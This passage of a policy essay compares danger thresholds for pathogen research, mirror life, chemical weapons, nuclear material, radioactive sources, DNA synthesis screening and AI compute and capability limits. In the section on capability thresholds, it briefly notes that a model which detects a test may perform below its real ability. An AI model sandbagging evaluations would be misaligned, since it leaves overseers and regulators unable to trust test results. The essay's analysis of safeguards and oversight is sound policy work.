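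In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls on this research, warned that the wording could lead agencies to implement the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". For example, researchers often adapt a human virus to mice to test vaccines. This changes the species the virus infects, which is the fifth outcome, and whether an agency may fund it depends on how much harm someone thinks the adapted virus could do.

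*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier federal rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones are based on possible consequences. A list is easy to apply but omits unforeseen pathogens, which a definition based on consequences covers. That definition also leads to more disputes about familiar organisms.

Another critic in the same SEJ article suspected that the government intended to discourage infectious disease research in general. Whatever the intention, vague rules with heavy penalties discourage permitted work. If a project is worth $1 million to a laboratory and five years without federal money would cost it $20 million, the laboratory should drop the project if it sees more than about a 5 per cent chance that officials will later call it prohibited.

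Critics could also call the policy too lax, since a private company can still do the forbidden experiments with its own money. Vagueness seems the worst of the three faults because it can make the policy both too strict and too lax. Given a vague definition, a cautious university will abandon safe projects, while a more ambitious one will interpret it narrowly.

### Mirror life

Mirror organisms appear only in the policy's footnotes, which place their creation under the first outcome. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but scientists might be able to in the next ten to thirty years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein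 and colleagues, 2026), published by the research institute RAND.

The fear is mostly about mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognize and destroy microbes using molecules that must fit the microbe's own, and many of these molecules would not fit a mirror bacterium. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it either. It could not digest most of the nutrients that ordinary bacteria eat, but it could use some that have no handedness, such as glycerol. It might therefore multiply in soil or in a patient's blood even without any special ability to cause disease.

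In December 2024, *Science* published *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a warning by 38 scientists. They thought mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in humans and in many animals and plants. Unless compelling evidence showed otherwise, they wanted nobody to create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell.

The case for banning mirror bacteria depends on inference from biochemistry, and nobody could test it directly without making the organism. A designer might make the bacterium dependent on an artificial nutrient, but a mutation could end that dependence, or someone could remove it. If that happened outdoors, the bacterium might be impossible to recover. The ban also disrupts little at present, because no company sells mirror organisms and no patient depends on them.

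Deciding which earlier steps to stop is harder. Chemists already make short mirror proteins and mirror strands of DNA or RNA, some of which may become useful drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. These molecules cannot reproduce, and few people want to forbid them. The dispute is mainly about the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, so a mirror version would make long mirror proteins much cheaper to produce. It would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to build. In 2022 Ting Zhu's laboratory in China reported a mirror enzyme that could produce the long RNA strands a mirror ribosome would need.

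Those who would stop research before anyone builds a mirror ribosome argue that too few obstacles to mirror life would remain afterward. Their opponents reply that a ribosome is not alive, that a working cell needs hundreds of other parts, and that an early ban would sacrifice medicines to prevent a danger that may be decades away. There is a similar argument about attempts to build an ordinary cell from non-living parts, because anyone who knew how to do so might be able to use the same method with mirror-image parts.

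The July policy barely addresses this dispute. It prohibits funding for creating a mirror organism, but a project to build a mirror ribosome would probably count as "potential" research only if experts saw a real chance that the project itself would produce an organism. Agencies could therefore fund every step except the last, one by one.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, three weeks after Sanders' office announced it in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on the most advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

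The definition of superintelligence changed before the bill appeared. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the final text requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. An AI system that only matched people at most office work might have been illegal under the first definition and legal under the second.

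A system also counts as superintelligent if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No laboratory could safely prove that a system had this ability. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, an essay about bans on human-level AI, argues that the law must intervene before harm occurs. It therefore recommends exact thresholds for concrete precursors, as in nuclear treaties.

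The bill names precursors but not exact thresholds. It would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) describes two of them, the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons; deceiving humans; and modifying its own functions.

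Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that the bill would criminalize systems already in use. In the press release introducing the bill, its sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", so by their account these models already have at least two of the forbidden traits.

Other evidence supports the objection. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of the use of AI in research. It would be risky for an engineer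 facing prison to argue that automating a quarter of the work is not the same as automating "the process". The trait of deceiving humans, taken literally, would also cover a program that bluffs at poker.

The sponsors could reply that present systems are dangerous enough to stop. Their bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until the new department had staff and rules, after which companies could apply for a charter to build advanced AI. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. If any one trait makes a system illegal, the department might find few advanced systems it could approve. Reason's objection therefore seems right about the drafting, though it does not refute the case for banning superintelligence.

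The wording matters more because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison and what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". Reason points out that they would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several current employees of AI companies nonetheless endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the present course would most likely end in existential catastrophe. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

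One alternative is to draw the line just ahead of existing systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's AI applications. This would avoid Reason's objection, but it would leave in use some systems that can already do part of the research needed to cross the line.

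### How far back to draw the line

Precursors are difficult to ban because they have other uses. Knowing which mutations help bird flu spread may help health officials decide what to look for in wild birds, a mirror ribosome could make drugs, and an AI system that speeds up AI research could also speed up AI safety research. Banning only the final product preserves these uses, but it lets lawful research bring everyone closer to that product.

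Sandberg and Nelson's chain-of-steps model gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose that lawful scientists complete and publish all the early steps, so that an attacker has to manage only the forbidden ones. With the same illustrative chances per step as before, the attacker's overall chances are:

| Forbidden steps | Weak actor | Powerful actor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 25% | 90% |
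| 4 | 6% | 81% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% |

Extending the ban from one step to two lowers the weak actor's chance of success by 25 percentage points, but the next step back lowers it by only 12.5 and the one after that by about 6. Earlier steps also tend to have more innocent uses, which a ban would block. If the final harm is not too extreme, the best place to start the ban is therefore probably a few steps before the end. For a true black ball it would be further back, because it is worth giving up a great deal to avoid even a 0.1 per cent chance of losing billions of lives.

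Banning precursors for everyone else would hardly change a powerful actor's chances, so it would do little to stop a determined state. Superintelligence is a special case because its most likely builders are large, well-known companies. A ban would stop them mainly through the threat of punishment, not by leaving them with too many difficult steps.

The pathogen policy handles uncertain precursors better than the AI bill does, because it places them in a "potential" class for review instead of forbidding them. Congress could likewise treat the six AI traits as grounds for review. Reviewers would need to ask what a project might produce and how many hard steps would remain if it succeeded. Otherwise, they could approve a series of projects that each looked harmless but together left the black ball only one step away.

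They would also have to revise the answer as tools improved. The government plans to review the pathogen policy at least every four years. That may be too slow for biology if AI makes difficult laboratory steps easier, and it would be too slow for AI research, where Anthropic's systems took over a quarter of the work in five months.

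## Licences and quantity thresholds for chemicals, nuclear material and DNA synthesis

Factories, hospitals and laboratories depend on many materials that could also be used in weapons, so banning those materials would do too much harm. Governments often control them by quantity instead. Anyone who makes, holds or buys more than a set amount must get a licence, report it or admit inspectors, while people who use less are mostly exempt. This can work only if weapon makers need the material and can't easily substitute another or get it outside the controls.

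### Toxic chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but must allow industry to use some of the same substances. Its text, published by the OPCW, which implements the treaty, groups chemicals into three schedules by their danger and their peaceful uses.

Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, their close chemical relatives, and the ingredients used in the final stage of making them, all of which have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, and industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals are also dangerous, but industry may make them in bulk. Phosgene, for example, killed many soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics.

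The thresholds rise as the peaceful uses grow. These are the yearly amounts that trigger each duty:

| Class | Declare above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g for research or medicine, any amount for defence against chemical weapons | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg of the incapacitating agent BZ, 100 kg of other toxic chemicals, 1 tonne of ingredients | 10 kg, 1 tonne and 10 tonnes |
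| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in all, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

A country may also hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, and must normally make them at a single small facility whose reaction vessels hold at most 100 litres each. A factory must declare its production, processing and consumption of Schedule 2 chemicals, but only its production of Schedule 3 chemicals.

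A plant's class depends on what it handles and how much, so its class can change from year to year. For Schedule 2 chemicals, routine inspection depends on quantities from the previous three calendar years. A factory that processed 12 tonnes of a Schedule 2 ingredient in 2026 and 5 tonnes a year after that would remain open to routine inspection until the end of 2029. After that it would still have to declare its 5 tonnes. For Schedule 3, only the previous year counts, so a factory that made 250 tonnes in 2026 and 100 tonnes a year from 2027 would no longer be open to routine inspection in 2028. A company that expects to cross a threshold next year must also declare it in advance.

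Inspections are also lighter for the lower classes of chemicals. Inspectors give 48 hours' notice of a visit to a Schedule 2 plant and may stay for 96 hours. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, they give 120 hours' notice and may stay for 24 hours. A country need not accept more than 20 inspections a year across those last two classes combined, or three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites if that is fewer. A country with 1,000 such sites would therefore receive at most 20 visits a year, an average of one per site every fifty years. Many declared plants fall below the threshold for inspection, which is generally ten times the threshold for declaration, as India's national authority for the treaty, NACWC, notes.

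Such thin coverage is tolerable for most factories, which have no reason to make weapons. For states that do have a reason, the treaty provides challenge inspections. Any member can demand one at a suspect site, and the accused state may get only 12 hours' notice of the location before the team reaches the country. But no member demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years, even though Syria gave them reason to.

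Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients. International teams removed and destroyed the declared stockpile, but inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW later concluded that Syrian government forces had used sarin in 2017. They also blamed those forces for several attacks with chlorine, which is not on any of the convention's schedules because water treatment and industry use so much of it.

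The chlorine attacks were still illegal, because the ban covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. The schedules determine only what states must declare and inspectors may check. This division is sensible because a list is always incomplete. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) records that members first amended the schedules in 2019, adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. They did so a year after an attack in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent, a type that Soviet chemists had developed decades earlier.

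### Nuclear material

A nuclear bomb needs kilograms of scarce plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measures danger in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is the approximate amount of a material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive.

The figure for plutonium is 8 kg. The figure for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, is 25 kg of that isotope. Ordinary reactor fuel is less enriched and would need further processing for use in a bomb, so its figure is 75 kg of uranium-235, or 1.5 tonnes of uranium at 5 per cent enrichment. The figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they are not strict minimums. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

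The deadlines for noticing a theft or diversion also depend on how useful the material is. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA set these goals beside its estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts:

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
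| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

As the first row shows, a state that diverted plutonium metal could finish making bomb parts from it three weeks before the deadline for detecting the diversion. The estimates assume that the state has already built its workshops, practised with substitute materials and tested the rest of the bomb. Few states would be so well prepared, but those planning a sudden diversion are the most likely to be.

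Detection is also uncertain, because inspectors cannot measure every item and must take samples. The 2001 glossary gives two standard targets for the probability of detecting missing material, 90 per cent and 20 per cent. Even a 20 per cent chance may deter a government that fears sanctions or an air strike. At 90 per cent, inspectors would still miss one diversion in ten, and a missed diversion could lead to a bomb and the loss of a city. That would be terrible, but far below Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization.

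The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The safeguards covered only specified items in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only selected facilities in the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. Most of the material already in weapons is therefore outside the system. This system is much weaker than the international ownership of dangerous nuclear plants that the United States proposed in 1946.

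A country's nuclear material accounts can be accurate but incomplete, as Iraq's were. Before 1991, inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared material and found none missing. After the Gulf War, they discovered a large secret enrichment programme, some of it at Tuwaitha, the complex they had been visiting. Iraq had also begun a crash effort in 1990 to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel, but the war interrupted it.

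The IAEA responded to such discoveries by checking whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted a model additional protocol. States that accept the protocol give inspectors more information and wider access. IAEA analysts now map the routes by which each state could acquire enough material for a bomb, including through secret plants. If they find no sign of undeclared activity in a state that has accepted the protocol, the IAEA can inspect some facilities there less often. The IAEA therefore grades states as well as materials, which puts inspectors where they are most useful but makes a mistaken judgment about a state more serious.

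A threshold can help detect a violation, but detection may not be enough, because other states must then be willing and able to act. In 1992 the IAEA's measurements indicated that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. Despite years of negotiation, North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Radioactive sources

Hospitals and factories also use small, intensely radioactive capsules that cannot produce a nuclear explosion but can injure or kill people nearby. An attacker might also use a "dirty bomb" to scatter the contents with explosives. The IAEA's *Categorization of Radioactive Sources* (2005) ranks these sources in five categories.

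Weight would be a poor measure, because a gram of one substance may be far more radioactive than a gram of another. Regulators instead divide a source's activity, A, by D, the activity at which that particular substance could cause severe injury if nobody controlled it. A source with A/D of 1,000 or more belongs in Category 1, as the Hazardous Substances Regulatory Authority's *Categorization of Generators and other Radiation Sources* (2021) specifies for Jamaica. NRC's *Categories of radiation sources*, a page from the American nuclear regulator, describes the danger in plain terms:

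| Category | Effect of being close to the unshielded source | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probably fatal within minutes to an hour | Radiotherapy machines, industrial irradiators |
| 2 | Possibly fatal within hours to days | Industrial radiography |
| 3 | Possibly fatal within days to weeks, though this is unlikely | Fixed industrial gauges |
| 4 | Permanent injury very unlikely | Portable gauges |
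| 5 | No permanent injury | Some analytical instruments |

The ratio gives only a first ranking. The IAEA then considers factors such as the source's physical form, its shielding and past accidents, and it acknowledges that the boundaries between categories are largely a matter of judgment. It advises against subdividing the categories, because finer distinctions would suggest more precision than the method has.

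The ranking also leaves out the cost of cleaning up after someone disperses a source, because this varies from country to country. In 1987 scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source. Four people died, and workers had to demolish houses and remove contaminated soil. A dirty bomb could similarly kill few people but make part of a city unusable, so a source's category may understate the total harm it could cause.

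The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2016 and again in 2022 that weaknesses in US licensing controls for radioactive sources could let someone without a legitimate need obtain dangerous material. It urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to apply stricter checks to Category 3 sources. The NRC's own requirements define only Categories 1 and 2, so the auditors were in effect objecting to the threshold it had set.

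The auditors seem right, because checking a buyer's licence costs little compared with evacuating a neighbourhood. Even so, the harm any one source can do is fairly limited. When the worst case is a contaminated district, a licensing system can still be good even if it occasionally fails.

### DNA synthesis

Scientists can order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want, and the company makes the molecule and posts it to them. In 2002 researchers announced that they had made poliovirus from chemically synthesized DNA, so someone might obtain a virus without having a sample. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private firms took the first steps to prevent misuse in the mid-2000s by developing screening software that gene synthesis companies could use voluntarily.

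To screen an order, a DNA synthesis company uses software to compare it with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and verifies that the customer is a real person or institution with a legitimate use for it. Most orders match nothing on the list and go ahead quickly. If one matches, staff can ask about the project, refuse the order or report it. The US guidance in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* also recommends that everyone involved keep records of who received sequences of concern.

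Checking every order can be inexpensive for a DNA synthesis company. If it receives a million orders a year, 1 per cent of them need human review, and each review costs $100, it would spend $1 million a year on reviews. At $9 million per death prevented, the reviews would be worthwhile if they prevented one expected death every nine years. A 1-in-10-million chance each year of stopping a pandemic that would kill 1.2 million people would be enough.

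The US government first tied DNA synthesis screening to research funding in a 2024 framework. On 5 November 2026 it issued a stronger policy, which will take full effect in October 2027. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, institutions with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA.

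The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test how well the screening works. Previously, the government relied on companies' assurances. Screeners must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

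The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which let laboratories make their own DNA. A new machine must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Bostrom would like a more restrictive arrangement, with only a few closely monitored DNA companies. Certification gives laboratories more choice and keeps prices competitive, but the government has to watch more suppliers and trust that nobody tampers with the machines.

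The policy's largest gap is that it binds only people who take federal money. Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do no screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that responsible firms must compete with those that skip it. The policy is poorly suited to stopping attackers, because a member of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual is unlikely to apply for a federal grant, while university scientists with grants already have careers to lose and biosafety committees watching them.

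Biosecurity experts welcomed the new US policy on synthetic DNA. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on *Science*'s coverage, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hoped it would lead companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch. The government encourages manufacturers to take back old machines but does not require it. Endy also doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work.

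Legislation could close much of the domestic gap. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require screening by every company selling to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. Firms that already screen would benefit from a rule that binds their competitors, but that is not a reason to reject it.

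A national law might also have effects abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market, even without a treaty. This is plausible for large exporters, but a company that sells only in its own country would not have that incentive.

By 2030, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants to keep it uncertain which suppliers would let a bad order through. This matters because, if 80 per cent of suppliers screen and nine-tenths of those would catch a particular order, someone who picks a supplier at random has a 72 per cent chance of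 being caught, while someone who knows which suppliers do not screen has almost no chance of being caught.

### Where quantity measures danger and where it fails

Quantity is a good measure for fissile material because a chain reaction dies out in a piece that is too small, where too many neutrons escape through the surface. Half the plutonium that a design needs therefore produces no nuclear explosion, while ten times the required amount is enough for ten bombs. The material does not multiply in storage, and making more takes a reactor or an enrichment plant. Such plants are too large to hide in a home, although Iraq hid some for years.

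Regulators can also weight quantities by the quality of the material. The IAEA counts enriched uranium in "effective kilograms", which are its weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of its enrichment. A kilogram at 90 per cent enrichment counts as 0.81 effective kilograms, 324 times as much as a kilogram at 5 per cent.

Poisons have no such sharp threshold, but a smaller amount can harm fewer people, so it makes sense to exempt a laboratory that makes a few grams for research. This is true even of poisons from living things, such as ricin, which comes from castor beans. Ricin cannot copy itself, so the Chemical Weapons Convention can sensibly control it by weight.

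Bacteria and viruses are different because they make more of themselves. One bacterium that divides every half-hour could have a million descendants in ten hours. For a pathogen that spreads between people, the amount that escapes hardly affects how bad the pandemic becomes. It mainly affects whether one starts. If each person infected at the outset has an independent chance p of starting a pandemic, and there are n of them, then

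probability of a pandemic = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p, the chance that one infected person starts a pandemic, is 20 per cent, which is within the range that Lipsitch and Inglesby used for laboratory infections. Ten infected people then give an 89 per cent chance of a pandemic, and a hundred make it virtually certain. A release that initially infects a hundred people therefore causes only five times the expected harm of one that infects a single person. If the pandemic would kill 20 million people, even one initial infection causes 4 million expected deaths, so a regulator could not find an amount small enough to exempt.

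Customers can cheaply copy DNA once they have it, so limiting how much they buy would achieve little. The American policy therefore sets its threshold by length, at 50 nucleotides, rather than by weight. Each position can hold any of four letters, so there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences of that length. A 50-nucleotide match with a dangerous virus is very unlikely to be chance, although a harmless relative may share the sequence. But a list of known sequences has the same weakness as the chemical schedules, because a new sequence might be dangerous too. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants NIST to test screening software against sequences that AI has designed.

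Screening also has to be much more reliable than nuclear accounting, because a single missed order could be enough for a pandemic, whereas a missed diversion of nuclear material may lead to a single bomb, after which the authorities can tighten the rules. As in the earlier "bio-doom" example, stopping nine-tenths of the attempts that would otherwise succeed would only buy time. According to 王, Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural pandemics.

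## Capability and compute thresholds for AI models

Anyone who has a copy of an AI model can make more at almost no cost, as with a virus, but building a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips. Governments can therefore measure the computation used to build a model, much as they measure kilograms of plutonium, and the European Union, California and New York have written computation thresholds into law. The companies that build the most advanced models also use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger added safeguards or a halt.

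### Counting operations

A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a language model, the kind behind chatbots, engineers estimate the number with a simple rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

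Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train counts as posing a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act start at 10²⁶ operations, and California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The model in the example would fall just below the EU threshold. With twice as many parameters, it would exceed that threshold but still be far below the states' threshold.

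The main advantage of counting operations is that a developer knows roughly how many a training run will need before it begins. A large run is also hard to hide because it needs so many chips. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40 per cent of the time would need almost 800 years to perform 10²⁵, so finishing in a month would take nearly 10,000 chips.

The problem with compute thresholds is that the danger comes from a model's abilities, and the same abilities take fewer operations every year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from Anthropic's safety policy in which efficiency triples annually. At that rate, developers could match a 10²⁵-operation model three years later with about 4 × 10²³ operations, far below any of the legal thresholds. The thresholds also exclude the computation used to run a finished model,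 which can matter a good deal. In one test of hacking ability, giving models ten times as many tokens improved their results by up to 59 per cent.

Risk also rises gradually, but legal duties begin at a fixed threshold. A model that took 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train is about as dangerous as one that took 10.1 × 10²⁴, but only the second comes under the stricter European rules, so developers have a reason to stop just below the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to provide ways to replace the measure itself as well as update the number. A regulator that only updated the number would have to cut it by two-thirds every year to keep up with a threefold annual gain in efficiency.

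Capability thresholds avoid this problem because testers directly measure what the model can do. But testers cannot test a model until it exists, and by then someone could steal it. The results also depend on how hard the testers try, and a model that detects a test may perform below its real ability. The two thresholds work better together, with compute used to choose which models to test and test results used to choose which models need safeguards. Even then, a small model with unexpected abilities could go untested.

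### What the companies have promised

Most leading developers publish a safety framework that describes the abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do if a model has them. METR catalogued twelve such policies in 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in versions dating from April 2025 to April 2026:

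| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important software flaws. Critical: does this against many of the best-defended systems without human help | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| Biological weapons | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training. Upper: significantly helps expert-backed teams do far more damage than COVID-19 | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does all the engineering itself | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
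| Automated AI research | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | A generation of improvement takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | Progress accelerates substantially compared with the past |

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the harm that would follow, so a model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic put off setting a cyber threshold in an earlier version of its policy and dropped the category in February 2026.

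Two models released in April 2026 show why such differences matter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten trials. OpenAI classified the model as High, added safeguards and started an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten trials, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. A company without a threshold can still restrict a dangerous model, but outsiders have no published rule to hold it to.

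A written threshold can also constrain a developer less than its wording suggests. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it acknowledged that "many models already" crossed its upper biological threshold, taken at face value. It said this very literal reading missed the risks it had in mind, and that it would probably revise the text. The threshold may well have been badly drafted, but a company that can reinterpret its own rule after seeing the test results is much less constrained than a laboratory licensed by someone else.

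The companies have been more careful with the lower biological thresholds. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High, and Anthropic provisionally declared that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its lower threshold, though neither company had definitive evidence. This is the right way to handle doubt, because placing a fat-tailed hazard in too low a tier can lead to extreme harm.

### From abilities to expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that every company would have to meet or exceed. They estimate the expected harm from deliberate misuse by multiplying the number of attempts, the probability of success and the harm per success, as in the earlier model with three hazards. They apply this formula to ten kinds of cyberattack, estimate how much harm AI would add to each, and scale the result by how freely people can use the AI model.

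One of the ten is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI. Half succeed, at an average cost of $4 million, for a total of $100 billion. A model as capable as Mythos Preview, if anyone could use it through the company's servers, would lead to 10 per cent more attempts, of which 60 per cent would succeed:

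5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The other nine kinds of attack bring the added harm to $67.9 billion a year, compared with about $500 billion that cybercrime would cost without AI. The figure changes enormously with the conditions of release:

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, on their own computers | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion |
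| The same, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Company staff only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted users is a range because skilled attackers are better at passing the checks. For instance, a state's hackers can pose as a legitimate business, which a petty fraudster usually can't do.

Anterola and colleagues compare the added harm with a limit of $1 billion a year. They take the figure from SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Safeguards on the model would have to remove about 98.5 per cent of the exposure from open access to bring the added harm below that limit (1 ÷ 67.9 ≈ 1.5 per cent). The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the law refers to a single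 incident and most of their total comes from many small frauds.

The dollar figures are only illustrative, because Anterola and colleagues chose the multipliers themselves and the yearly cost of cybercrime could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even at the low end, open access through the company's servers would add $13.6 billion a year.

The calculation assumes that AI does not help defenders, which overstates the harm, or existing criminals, which understates it. If AI tools prevented three-quarters of the added harm from the less skilled kinds of attack, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. If AI raised existing criminals' success rate from 50 to 60 per cent, ransomware against large companies would cost an extra $32 billion a year rather than $12 billion.

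The calculation also leaves out the most extreme outcomes. Its costliest attack does $10 billion in damage, a severe loss for a country but far below Bostrom's threshold. A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe would use up the whole $1 billion allowance by itself. Access for vetted users looks acceptable in the table partly because the calculation excludes such events.

### A floor for hacking but not for biology

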